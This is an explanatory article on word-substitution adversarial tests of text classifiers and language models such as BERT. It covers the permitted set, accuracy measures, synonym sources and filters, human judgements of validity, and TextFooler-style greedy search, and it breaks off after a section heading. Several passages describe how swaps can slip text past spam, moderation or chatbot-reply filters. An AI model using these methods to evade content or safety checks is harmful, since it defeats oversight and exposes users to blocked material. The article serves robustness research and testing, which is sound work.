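# Word-substitution tests of language models: how they work and what they can show

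## What a word-substitution test measures

A word-substitution test checks whether a language model's answer stays the same after a small change of wording. The tester replaces one or more words of a text with near-synonyms, runs the model again, and checks whether its answer has changed even though the correct answer has not. Researchers developed the method on text classifiers, which sort texts into categories, and now also apply it to large language models.

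In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) examined altered sentences that existing attacks had produced and noticed that the same words kept appearing in different positions. One of them was "online". Adding that single word to a business story made a news classifier file it under technology, and this worked on many stories. A human editor would still file a report on a retailer's profits under business if the word "online" were added to it.

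### Text classifiers

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list. AG's News, a collection of articles used in much of this research, has four labels: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The classifier computes a score for each label, usually scaled so that the scores add up to 1, and returns the label with the highest score. Suppose a story scores 0.90 for business and 0.07 for science and technology. If substituting a word changes those scores to 0.60 and 0.37, the label is still business, but if it changes them to 0.45 and 0.52, the label becomes science and technology.

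Other classifiers score each category separately. The harmful-content model in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide returns 13 scores between 0 and 1, a yes-or-no flag for each category, and one overall flag. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. Developers can request the same scores for a chatbot's reply and check them before showing it to the user. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

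Spam filtering is the most familiar use. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. MIT CSAIL's *Hey Alexa* adds the flagging of hate speech, and Xu and colleagues mention the detection of misinformation. Checking chatbot replies is a newer use. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, describes a bank whose chatbot answers routine questions but must never appear to give financial advice, since that could make the bank liable. A classifier reads each reply first and holds back the ones that look like advice. The bank would want to know whether one harmless change of wording can get a reply past that check.

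A large language model can also act as a classifier when a prompt asks it to choose from a list of labels. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3 as classifiers without training them for the task. The definitions below apply unchanged to such a model, as long as its output counts as one answer from a known list.

### The permitted set and adversarial examples

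The tester must first decide which changes to a text are fair. Here x is the original text, y is its correct label and f(x) is the model's answer. The permitted set, S(x), contains x and every altered version of it that the test counts as fair. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) defines this set using a way of altering the text, such as swapping in synonyms, and a list of constraints that every altered text must meet, such as a minimum similarity to the original.

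MIT CSAIL gives an example from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." An attack changed "contrived" to "engineered", "situations" to "circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and a model that had classified the original correctly misclassified the new version. If those three swaps are the only ones allowed, each of the three words has two possible forms, so S(x) contains 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 texts. In general, a text of L words with k substitutes for each word has (k + 1)^L permitted versions. Many tests also limit the number of words replaced at once to R. With R = 1, the review sentence has four permitted versions, the original and one for each swap.

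An adversarial example is an altered text that the model gets wrong although the correct answer has not changed. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) point out that changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change a model's verdict, so a model that switches from positive to negative has made no mistake. A computer cannot check directly that the correct answer is the same, so in practice testers use membership of S(x) instead. How well this works depends on how they choose the substitutes. The test of Xu and colleagues, for example, allows any word in the vocabulary if an automatic measure rates the new sentence as close enough to the old one, so a word like "online" can appear where no synonym list would have put it.

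Published definitions also differ in what they compare the model's answer on the altered text with. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require it to differ from the model's answer on the original text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, require it to differ from the correct label. The two definitions agree whenever the model gets the original text right, but they can differ when it gets the original wrong, since a changed answer may well be an improvement.

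### What the tester can see

The tester's access to the model limits which methods they can use to search for a version of the text that causes an error. With white-box access, the tester can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which estimate how much each possible change would push the answer towards an error. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's outputs, which are its scores in the soft-label form and just its chosen answer in the hard-label form.

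Testing is much harder without the scores. In the soft-label case, a tester can see that a swap has made progress when it lowers the score for "business" from 0.90 to 0.60, and the search can build on that swap. In the hard-label case, the model returns "business" both before and after the swap, so the tester learns only that the swap was not enough. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, say that most commercial interfaces give no scores, and Liang and colleagues call the hard-label setting the most realistic one. That is a fair generalisation, but some services do return scores, and OpenAI's moderation service is a prominent example.

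Research moved from attacks that need more access to the model to attacks that need less. Attacks on spam filters date back to at least 2004, but the modern work begins with HotFlip in 2017, a white-box method that mostly swapped single characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried it on whole words, with rules to protect the meaning and at most two replacements per sentence, and got 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had judged correctly. A few months later, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used only the model's scores and changed its answer on 97% of film reviews, and on 70% of sentence pairs in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the increase probably comes from looser limits, since this attack could replace up to a fifth of the words in a review, and reviews have many more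 words than single sentences do. Jin and colleagues then built TextFooler, which they presented at a conference in 2020, and tested it on BERT, a widely used language model of the time with 110 million parameters. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% on film reviews and from 97.8% to 19.3% on detecting fake news.

### Four measures

Four numbers summarise a test, and people often confuse them. An invented test set of 100 texts shows how they differ. Suppose a model labels 90 of the texts correctly before anyone alters them. An attack then searches for damaging versions of those 90 and finds one for 63 of them. Because the texts are short, the tester then runs the model on every permitted version of the remaining 27 and finds that 7 have a damaging version the attack missed.

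| Group of texts | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 10 |
| Right at first, and the attack finds a damaging version | 63 |
| Right at first, with a damaging version that the attack misses | 7 |
| Right on every permitted version | 20 |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the model answers correctly, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Accuracy under attack is the share still correct after the attack's search, here 7 + 20 = 27 out of 100, or 27%. Worst-case accuracy is the share of texts that the model gets right on every version in the permitted set, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The attack success rate is the share of correctly answered unaltered texts for which the attack finds a version that changes the answer. Its denominator is therefore 90 rather than 100, and the rate is 63 out of 90, or 70%.

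Leaving the ten wrong texts out of that last calculation is deliberate. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only texts that their models had classified correctly, so that the models' ordinary mistakes would not muddy the result. Otherwise a poor model would hand the attack free successes. Three of the numbers are therefore tied together:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

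In the example, 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. Published figures allow the same check. Li and colleagues report a BERT news classifier with 94.5% clean accuracy and a TextFooler success rate of 79.6%, which gives 19.3% accuracy under attack. They report 19.1%, probably because they measured clean accuracy and ran the attack on slightly different samples. The check can also help identify the denominator when a paper describes it vaguely. Li and colleagues divide by "all texts attempted", which must mean only the texts that the model got right, because dividing by the whole test set would have given a success rate of about 94.5 − 19.1 = 75.4%.

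Accuracy under attack depends on which attack is used. The same BERT classifier scored 19.1% under the TextFooler attack, 23.5% under TextBugger and 27.2% under BERT-Attack. Accuracy also depends on which substitutions are permitted. As Yoo and colleagues note, a looser set gives the search more candidates and so a higher success rate. If a paper reports a better attack but has loosened the constraints without saying so, the attack may not be an improvement.

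### Robustness as a claim about every version

A model is robust on a text x with correct label y if

f(x') = y for every x' in S(x).

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition. Its "robust accuracy" is the share of test texts that satisfy the definition, which is the same as worst-case accuracy. Since the original text x belongs to its own permitted set, a model that gets x wrong cannot be robust on it.

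The important word is "every". One version x' in S(x) with f(x') ≠ y refutes the claim, and it makes no difference how the tester came across it or how many other versions the model handled correctly. Anybody can confirm the refutation with a single query. (A critic may still object that x' should never have been in the permitted set, but that is a complaint about the set.)

A failed search proves much less than a successful one. If S(x) has a million versions and the attack tried 2,000 of them without success, any of the other 998,000 could still be damaging. The attack of Alzantot and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds and recorded a failure if it had found nothing by then, so a failure shows only that those 20 rounds found nothing. Yoo and colleagues ran several search methods against the same BERT classifier, on the same restaurant and business reviews, with the same permitted set. A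 quick method succeeded on 33.2% of the texts, using 55 queries on average, and a slow one succeeded on 47.2%, using more than 20,000. So at least 14 in every 100 texts had a damaging version that the quick search missed.

Some testers limit the number of queries an attacker can make. Li and colleagues allow at most 50 per word of the text, or about 2,200 for an average news item in their data, because, they argue, hardly any model holds up against unlimited queries. This is a sensible way to compare defences, but the resulting accuracy measures resistance only to an attacker with that limit, and a higher limit could lower it.

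For any attack that stays inside S(x), the three accuracies always fall in the same order:

worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

Both inequalities hold for each text. The first holds because if the model is right on every permitted version, the attack cannot succeed, so the text also counts as correct under attack. The second holds because a text the model got wrong originally also counts as wrong under attack. Averaging over the test set preserves both inequalities.

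An attack can easily leave S(x) by accident. Jia and colleagues explain that the original attack of Alzantot and colleagues replaced words one at a time and looked up new substitutes based on the text as already altered. One swap could therefore allow or rule out others, and the same word could change several times, moving further from its original meaning each time. Such an attack can produce a text outside S(x) that causes an error in a model that is right on every text in S(x), so accuracy under attack can fall below worst-case accuracy. Jia and colleagues fixed this by defining all substitutes relative to the original text and forbidding repeated swaps.

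With the attack confined in this way, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. How close the bound is depends on the model. Jia and colleagues could measure the uncertainty because they also had a lower bound, the share of texts with a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no permitted version changes the answer. They trained one film-review classifier specifically to make such proofs possible. It scored 75.0% under attack and had certificates for 74.2% of the reviews, so its worst-case accuracy is between those two figures. A second classifier of the same design, trained on extra copies of the reviews with randomly swapped words, scored 35.2% under attack and had certificates for only 0.3%, so its worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%.

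## Which replacement words are allowed, and whether the meaning survives

All of these accuracies depend on the permitted set, S(x), which the tester has to build. The tester usually collects candidate substitutes for each word, often dozens, and then filters out those that would change the meaning or break the grammar. Many bad substitutes remain after filtering. The count depends on whether researchers ask readers if the meaning is the same or only if the label still fits.

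### Where the candidates come from

The obvious source of replacement words is a dictionary such as WordNet, which groups English synonyms into sets, with a separate set for each sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of the review "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and the only other word in that set is "commend". The set for another sense, to push for something, includes "urge" and "advocate". An attack called PWWS pools the sets for every sense, so it could produce "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee sorted 26,600 PWWS replacements in news items and found that about 20% were synonyms in the right sense and about 75% were synonyms in a wrong one.

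Word vectors are a second source of replacement words. A word vector is a list of numbers, typically 300 of them, that a program learns from the words that appear near a given word in a large body of text. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors lie close together. To correct this, *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) adjusts existing vectors to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms further apart. The method is also designed to preserve the original distances between neighbouring words, so that when a word moves, its neighbours move with it, as *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) explains.

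The synonym pairs came from the Paraphrase Database (PPDB), which labels pairs of words by how they are related, and the antonym pairs came from both PPDB and WordNet. On a standard test of word similarity, the adjustment raised the score of one widely used set of vectors from 0.41 to 0.58. WordNet's antonyms alone raised it to 0.52 and PPDB's synonyms alone to 0.46, so moving antonyms apart helped more than moving synonyms together. The tester then takes as substitutes the k words whose adjusted vectors are nearest to the original word's. Alzantot and colleagues used k = 8, and Jin and colleagues used k = 50 for TextFooler.

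The third source is a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words. The tester hides one word and takes the model's top predictions for the gap. In a variant, the tester leaves the word in place and takes the words that the model ranks highest for that position. Two attacks that work this way, BERT-Attack and BAE, take about 50 candidates per word. A third, CLARE, takes every word that the model gives a probability above 0.005, which is 42 words on average. These candidates usually fit the context but may not keep the meaning, since "dull" fits the gap in "the film was ___" as well as "gripping" does.

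Chiang and Lee also compared the vectors with both BERT methods. They took words that TextFooler had changed in news items, collected 30 candidates for each word from each source, and sorted the candidates automatically using WordNet.

| Average number among 30 candidates | Adjusted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
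| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

The bottom row probably makes the candidates look worse than they are, because it includes any word that WordNet does not list as a synonym, and Chiang and Lee did not ask human readers about those words. Still, WordNet lists only about one in 100 candidates as a synonym in the right sense, so preserving the meaning depends almost entirely on the filters.

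### The filters

TextFooler's filters are typical. The attack does not replace very common words such as "the" and "when". It then checks that each candidate is the same part of speech as the original, although the version Chiang and Lee describe lets nouns and verbs replace each other. That may be how "a man with headphones is biking" became "a man with headphones is motorcycle", an error Jin and colleagues report themselves.

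Next comes a minimum similarity between the two word vectors. Papers express it in different units, but for vectors u and v of length 1, separated by an angle θ, the units are easy to convert:

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos θ

Alzantot and colleagues allowed a squared distance of at most 0.5, which is the same as a cosine of at least 0.75. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as TextFooler's minimum cosine, but two later studies of the attack report 0.5, which allows many more words.

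TextFooler then checks each substitution in context with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole passage into one vector. It uses these vectors to compare the 15 words around the substitution before and after the change. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a review contained the phrase "melrose place", and the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was on and with "mise" when it was off.

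Some attacks add a grammar check, and some limit the number of words they replace (R). BERT-Attack may change up to 40% of the words, so R = 8 for a 20-word sentence. The table gives the main settings, mostly taken from Chiang and Lee and from *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021).

| Attack | Candidates per word | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity |
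|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | 8, from vectors | 0.75 | none |
| PWWS | all WordNet synonyms | none | none |
| TextFooler | 50, from vectors | 0.5 | 0.878 |
| BERT-Attack | 48, from BERT | none | 0.2 |
| BAE | 50, from BERT | none | 0.936 |

The sentence check applies to the altered text as a whole, so two swaps may each pass alone and fail together. With such a check, (k + 1)^L is therefore only an upper limit on the number of permitted versions in S(x).

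### One headline through the whole pipeline

Chiang and Lee reprint a news item headlined "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". For each stage, the table gives one substitute for a word in the headline that a careful editor might accept and one that the editor would refuse. Nearly all of these substitutes come from the real candidate lists for this headline. The exceptions are in the dictionary row, where "escort" is WordNet's synonym for "date" in the sense of a romantic companion.

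| Stage | Good substitute | Bad substitute | What happens to the bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | team → squad | date → escort | Enters, unless the tester checks senses |
| Adjusted vectors | team → squad | team → appliance | Enters as a near neighbour |
| Masked language model | team → group | team → helicopter | Enters as a word that fits the gap |
| Part of speech | private → personal | private → secretly | Removed |
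| Word similarity | team → squad | team → remit | Passes at 0.5 |
| Sentence similarity | private → independent | private → public | Probably passes |
| Grammar | sets → determines | sets → determine | Often passes |
| Cap on changes | one word replaced | six of nine words replaced | Removed by a 40% cap |

TextFooler has no such cap. It rewrote the headline as "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight", which helped change a BERT classifier's answer.

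The "probably" and "often" in the last column rest on experiments by Chiang and Lee. They measured how well a threshold on word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from bad substitutes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The threshold scored 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms and 0.43, worse than guessing, against other forms of the same word. A form such as "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than "commend" is, so a stricter threshold favours substitutes that are usually ungrammatical.

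Sentence similarity did worse. When Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words of each news item, antonyms lowered the score hardly more than synonyms did. Even random common words mostly left it above 0.80, and many attacks set their minimum score at around 0.85 or lower. This is probably because two passages that share nearly all their words get similar vectors, whatever the remaining words mean. So if an attack uses BERT's suggested replacements without a word-similarity filter, little stops it from replacing "private" with "public".

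Chiang and Lee also tested LanguageTool, a free grammar checker. They took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to a wrong form. The checker then reported 0.97 errors per item.

### Does the meaning survive?

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers judge successful examples from TextFooler and from the attack of Alzantot and colleagues. They sampled 100 examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten workers' answers on each. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the other attack, both below the threshold of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues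 had set.

Jin and colleagues had reported much better results for TextFooler. Their two judges rated the similarity of original and altered film-review sentences at 0.91 out of 1. The two studies used different samples, but they also asked judges different questions. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two passages "similar" when most of the words match, even if the few that differ reverse the meaning.

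In a second task, workers saw original and altered film-review sentences in random order and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69% of the time, where guessing at random would give 50%. They wrongly flagged 19% of the original sentences and caught 57% of the ones TextFooler had altered, so the other 43% passed for human writing.

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that matched readers' judgements. Workers rated word pairs and then whole passages at different levels of similarity, and their average ratings reached "agree" at a word similarity of about 0.9 and a sentence similarity of 0.98. TFAdjusted is their version of TextFooler with these thresholds and a grammar check. Readers rated its texts about 4 on average, but it failed far more often than the original TextFooler.

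| Texts | TextFooler success rate | TFAdjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Full film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the fall in success comes from the word threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed only this threshold, success on film-review sentences rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence threshold instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to just 11.6%.

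They conclude that models are fairly robust to substitutions that preserve meaning and grammar. The figures support a weaker claim. Hauser and colleagues object that such strict thresholds also reject lower-scoring swaps that readers would have accepted, so the low success rates partly reflect good substitutes that the attack could no longer use. TFAdjusted's record of no new grammatical errors should also be read with caution, because the checker used to certify its texts misses most wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted's examples often consist of these errors, such as changing "vote" to "voted" and "market" to "marketed".

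Hauser and colleagues reached the most negative conclusion. They studied four attacks on BERT and had crowd workers rate single substitutions from 1 to 7. For each attack, the workers rated 100 bare word pairs and another 100 shown with a few words of context. With context, the share of substitutions rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. PWWS's average rating fell from 3.83 for bare pairs to 2.70 in context, as one would expect from a method that ignores word senses.

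Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every swap in a successful example would be acceptable. If p(i) is the share of examples with i changed words and q is the share of single swaps that readers accept, then

share of valid examples ≈ sum over i of p(i) × qⁱ

With q = 0.24, an example has a 24% chance of being valid with one swap, about 6% with two, and just over 1% with three. The estimated share of valid examples was around 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of these examples do not preserve meaning.

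The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is false. They argue that the true share is probably even lower, since readers who accept each change alone may reject several together. But assuming independence can also make the estimate too low. Suppose half of all texts are easy to alter, with q = 0.48, and the other half are impossible, with q = 0. The average is still 0.24, but the share of two-swap examples that are valid is 11.5%, twice what the formula gives. The estimate also depends on a strict definition of validity, under which one doubtful swap makes the whole text invalid.

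### Does the label survive?

An adversarial example only needs the correct answer to stay the same, and a film review can lose much of its meaning and still be plainly negative. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reviewer who calls a film one of the "dullest" they have seen. TextFooler changed this word to "neatest", and another attack changed it to "deepest". Both changes made the classifier label the review positive, yet people who read the full altered reviews gave them the most negative rating possible. Although "neatest" is a terrible synonym for "dullest", the rest of the review still made the reviewer's opinion clear.

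The largest human study is Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy's *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). In it, 378 people labelled film and business reviews of up to 50 words as positive or negative. Some reviews were original and others had been altered by one of nine attacks, and participants never saw both versions of the same text. They gave the expected label to 89% of the originals and 72% of the altered texts, so the alterations lowered the rate by about 17 points. For four of the nine attacks, including TextFooler at 86%, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant. For BAE and CLARE, the rate was 55%, little better than guessing.

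Naturalness was much worse. The participants judged 60% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21% of the originals. They also saw new grammatical errors in 41% of the altered texts they compared with originals, while LanguageTool found errors in only 18%.

Texts with more changed words looked more suspicious, but they kept their labels just as often. In Hauser and colleagues' formula, validity falls with every extra swap, which fits this result poorly if validity is taken to mean keeping the label. Keeping the meaning and keeping the label seem different enough that measuring one reveals little about the other.

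Xu and colleagues found the same gap. They asked annotators to rate the similarity of original and altered film-review sentences out of 5 and to say whether the label still applied. They tested TextFooler, CLARE and their own method, SP-Attack, which changes a single word. The similarity ratings were almost equal, at 3.93 for TextFooler, 3.96 for CLARE and 4.02 for SP-Attack, but the label still applied in 69% of cases for TextFooler, 83% for CLARE and 93% for SP-Attack. The table compares these results with those of the other studies.

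| Study | Texts | TextFooler: label kept | Others: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Film-review sentences | 92% | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Film-review sentences | 69% | CLARE 83%, SP-Attack 93% |
| Xu and colleagues | News items | 80% | CLARE 82%, SP-Attack 87% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Short reviews | 86% | CLARE 55%, BAE 55% |
| Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues | Full film reviews | 93% | BAE 82%, human writers 58% |

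A range of 69% to 93% for one attack is wide. Text length probably explains some of it, because a bad substitution is less likely to obscure the verdict of a full review than that of a single sentence. The studies also used different classifiers, annotators and criteria for deciding whether a label still applied. It would therefore be unwise to apply a validity figure from one test to another.

News items can keep their label even when most of the substituted words are not synonyms. By Chiang and Lee's automatic classification, 91% of the words that TextFooler substituted in news items while attacking BERT were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word. Yet Xu and colleagues' annotators judged that 80% of its altered news items kept their label. For example, if "team" became "remit" in a story about a rocket launch, few people would then classify the story as sport.

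### Can people do better?

People preserved the sentiment of film reviews less often than automatic attacks did, which is surprising because one would expect people to be good at choosing synonyms. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked 43 crowd workers to alter 170 reviews one word at a time while preserving the meaning and grammar. After every change, the workers saw the prediction of a RoBERTa classifier, a close relative of BERT, and the screen highlighted the words that most influenced it. The workers changed the classifier's answer on 49% of the reviews, compared with 99% for TextFooler on the same reviews and 43% for BAE. Other readers judged that only 58% of the workers' successful examples kept the original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for the four automatic attacks.

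Among the examples that kept the original verdict, the human ones were about as natural as the machine-made ones. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) later found that people chose more common words than the algorithms did. Both tended to replace words with rarer ones, but in the classifier's training texts the original word was typically about 1.8 times as common as a person's substitute and about 12 times as common as TextFooler's. People also replaced sentiment words slightly more often than the algorithms did, which may be why so many of the human examples lost the original verdict.

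In the 2021 data, human alterations that failed to change the classifier's answer kept their sentiment 90% of the time, compared with 58% for those that succeeded. For BAE, the figures were 97% and 82%. This makes sense, because changing the correct answer is a sure way to change a good classifier's answer. Any test that searches for changed answers will therefore tend to select invalid texts, so a tester has to measure validity on the successful examples, not on a random sample of permitted versions.

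### Odd wording can still do harm

An attacker may not need to write naturally, although critics of these attacks often count unnatural wording as a failure. A spammer needs the recipient to understand the offer, and a clumsily worded insult is still insulting. Morris and colleagues mention people who download illegally shared documents, knowing that somebody has altered the file but not caring as long as the content is intact. In cases like these, a filter fails if it lets the text through, however odd the wording.

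Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that many harmful texts do have to convince a human reader. A phishing email full of strange vocabulary may get past the spam filter but fail to deceive the recipient. They accept, though, that the right criteria depend on the threat, which seems sensible. Naturalness matters when an attacker has to deceive a reader, and even more when there is no attacker. The bank that checks its chatbot's replies wants to know about wordings the chatbot might really produce, not unlikely ones such as "privy remit".

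A substitution must still preserve the correct label. If it turns an abusive message into a harmless one, a filter that lets the new message through has classified it correctly.

### Correcting a success rate for invalid examples

Suppose an attack succeeds on a share A of the texts that the model first answered correctly, and readers find that a share v of the successful examples keep their label. The attack has then produced a valid adversarial example for this share of the texts:

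corrected success rate = A × v

The figures of Xu and colleagues for BERT classifiers give the following results.

| Texts and attack | Raw success rate | Label kept | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 72.4% | 69% | 50.0% |
| Film reviews, CLARE | 90.0% | 83% | 74.7% |
| Film reviews, SP-Attack | 93.5% | 93% | 87.0% |
| News, TextFooler | 65.2% | 80% | 52.2% |
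| News, CLARE | 84.4% | 82% | 69.2% |
| News, SP-Attack | 82.7% | 87% | 71.9% |

On news, CLARE has a higher raw rate than SP-Attack but a lower corrected one. The corrected ranking is uncertain, because even with 100 rated examples, a share of about 85% has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way. The same correction changes accuracy under attack to clean accuracy × (1 − A × v). The film-review classifier had a clean accuracy of 87.7%, so its accuracy under TextFooler rises from 24.2% to 43.9%. That is still poor, since even after the correction the attack succeeds on half of the reviews the classifier first got right.

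Readers make mistakes too, and v should allow for them. Let b be the share of unaltered texts that readers label as expected, and m the share of altered ones. If there are two labels and every invalid text has clearly switched to the other one, readers will match the old label on a valid text with probability b and on an invalid one with probability 1 − b. Then m = v × b + (1 − v) × (1 − b), which gives

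v = (m + b − 1) / (2b − 1)

For all nine attacks in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, b = 0.888 and m = 0.719, so v is about 78%. If invalid texts are instead so muddled that readers can only guess, then v = (m − 0.5) / (b − 0.5), which gives 56%. The two formulas nearly agree for TextFooler, at 96% and 93%, but for BAE they give 57% and 14%. Anyone correcting BAE's success rate therefore needs to let readers answer "unclear" as well as "positive" and "negative".

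Even if v is measured perfectly, A × v is only a lower bound on the share of correctly answered texts with a valid version that causes an error. An attack normally stops at its first success. If that version turns out to be invalid, the correction counts the attempt as a failure, even though another permitted version might have kept the label and still caused an error. A tester can tighten the bound by resuming the search whenever readers reject an example.

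## How attacks search for a damaging substitution

A 20-word sentence with 50 substitutes for each word has up to 51^20, or about 10^34, permitted versions. An attack can try only a tiny fraction of them, so its success depends on choosing well. When the model returns scores, the attack can treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Among the texts x' in S(x), it looks for the one with the highest value of

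1 − F_y(x')

where F_y(x') is the model's score for the correct label y. With two labels, the answer changes once F_y(x') falls below 0.5.

### Greedy search

Most attacks work towards that point one word at a time. TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues built, is the standard example:

1. Query the original text and record the score for its correct label.
2. Delete each word in turn, query the shortened text, and record how far the score falls. This fall is the word's importance. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's score.
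3. Sort the words by importance and drop very common ones such as "the".
4. Take the most important remaining word and query the text with each substitute that passes the filters.
5. If any substitute changes the label, stop and return the one that keeps the text most similar to the original.
6. Otherwise, keep the substitute that lowers the score the most, as long as it lowers it at all, and go back to step 4 with the next word.

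Suppose a model gives a negative review a score of 0.95 for negative. If deleting "contrived" lowers the score to 0.70 and deleting "totally" lowers it to 0.90, their importances are 0.25 and 0.05, so the attack starts with "contrived". If the best substitute, "engineered", lowers the score to 0.62, the attack keeps it and moves on to "totally" in the altered text.

For a text of L words with k candidate substitutes per word, the search needs one query for the original text, L to rank the words and at most L × k to test the substitutes. For a 20-word film-review sentence with k = 50, the maximum is 1 + 20 + 1,000 = 1,021 queries. Against BERT, TextFooler used 166 on average. For full reviews of 215 words, the maximum is 10,966 and the average was 1,134. The averages are lower because the filters reject many substitutes before the model is queried, and most searches succeed before they reach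 the last word.

On long texts, ranking takes a large share of the queries, and several researchers have tried to reduce that number. One method deletes half of the text at a time, keeps the half whose removal hurts the score more, and splits that half again until one word is left. This finds an influential word in a 215-word review with about 16 queries instead of 215. But Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, found that the whole attack then needed more queries against a small relative of BERT, 484 on average compared with 425 for ordinary ranking, probably because the halving has to start again for every further word, while ordinary ranking is done only once. Their own method finds the most influential sentence first and then searches inside it. It needed 362 queries, about 15% fewer than ordinary ranking,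 and its success rate was 98% instead of 99%.

Ranking mainly helps an attack succeed with few changes, and the order matters much less if the attack may replace every word. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random instead of by importance, BERT's accuracy under attack on film-review sentences rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. Yoo and colleagues also tried a random order, but they let the search continue through the whole text. With one permitted set, the attack succeeded on 17.6% of the sentences with the random order and 17.0% with the deletion ranking, and the random order needed fewer than half as many queries.

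### Two harmless swaps that do damage together

Greedy search can miss a damaging version even in a very small permitted set. In an invented example, the original text is the positive review "A simple story, quietly told." The tester allows "modest" or "plain" for "simple" and "softly" for "quietly", so S(x) has 3 × 2 = 6 texts, including the original. The table gives the model's score for positive on each.

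| | "quietly" | "softly" |
|---|---|---|
| "simple" | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| "modest" | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| "plain" | 0.82 | 0.40 |

Using either "plain" or "softly" alone raises the score slightly, but using both lowers it to 0.40 and changes the label to negative.

TextFooler never tries "plain" and "softly" together. If "simple" ranks first, the attack tries "modest" and "plain", keeps "modest" because its score of 0.70 is lower, and then tries "softly" in the altered text. That raises the score to 0.72, so the attack keeps "quietly" and fails. If "quietly" ranks first, the attack rejects "softly" at once and again ends with "modest". A more thorough greedy search, which compares every possible swap of every word before each move, also starts with "modest" and fails. It tries five of the six permitted texts, all except the damaging one.

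Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partly altered texts instead of one. With a beam of two, the search keeps the "modest" and "plain" versions after the first round, tries "softly" in both, and finds the pair. A beam of b texts needs roughly b times as many queries as keeping one. The search can still miss a combination if all its parts look useless at first, because it will have dropped them in favor of other texts.

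### When greedy search comes close to the best

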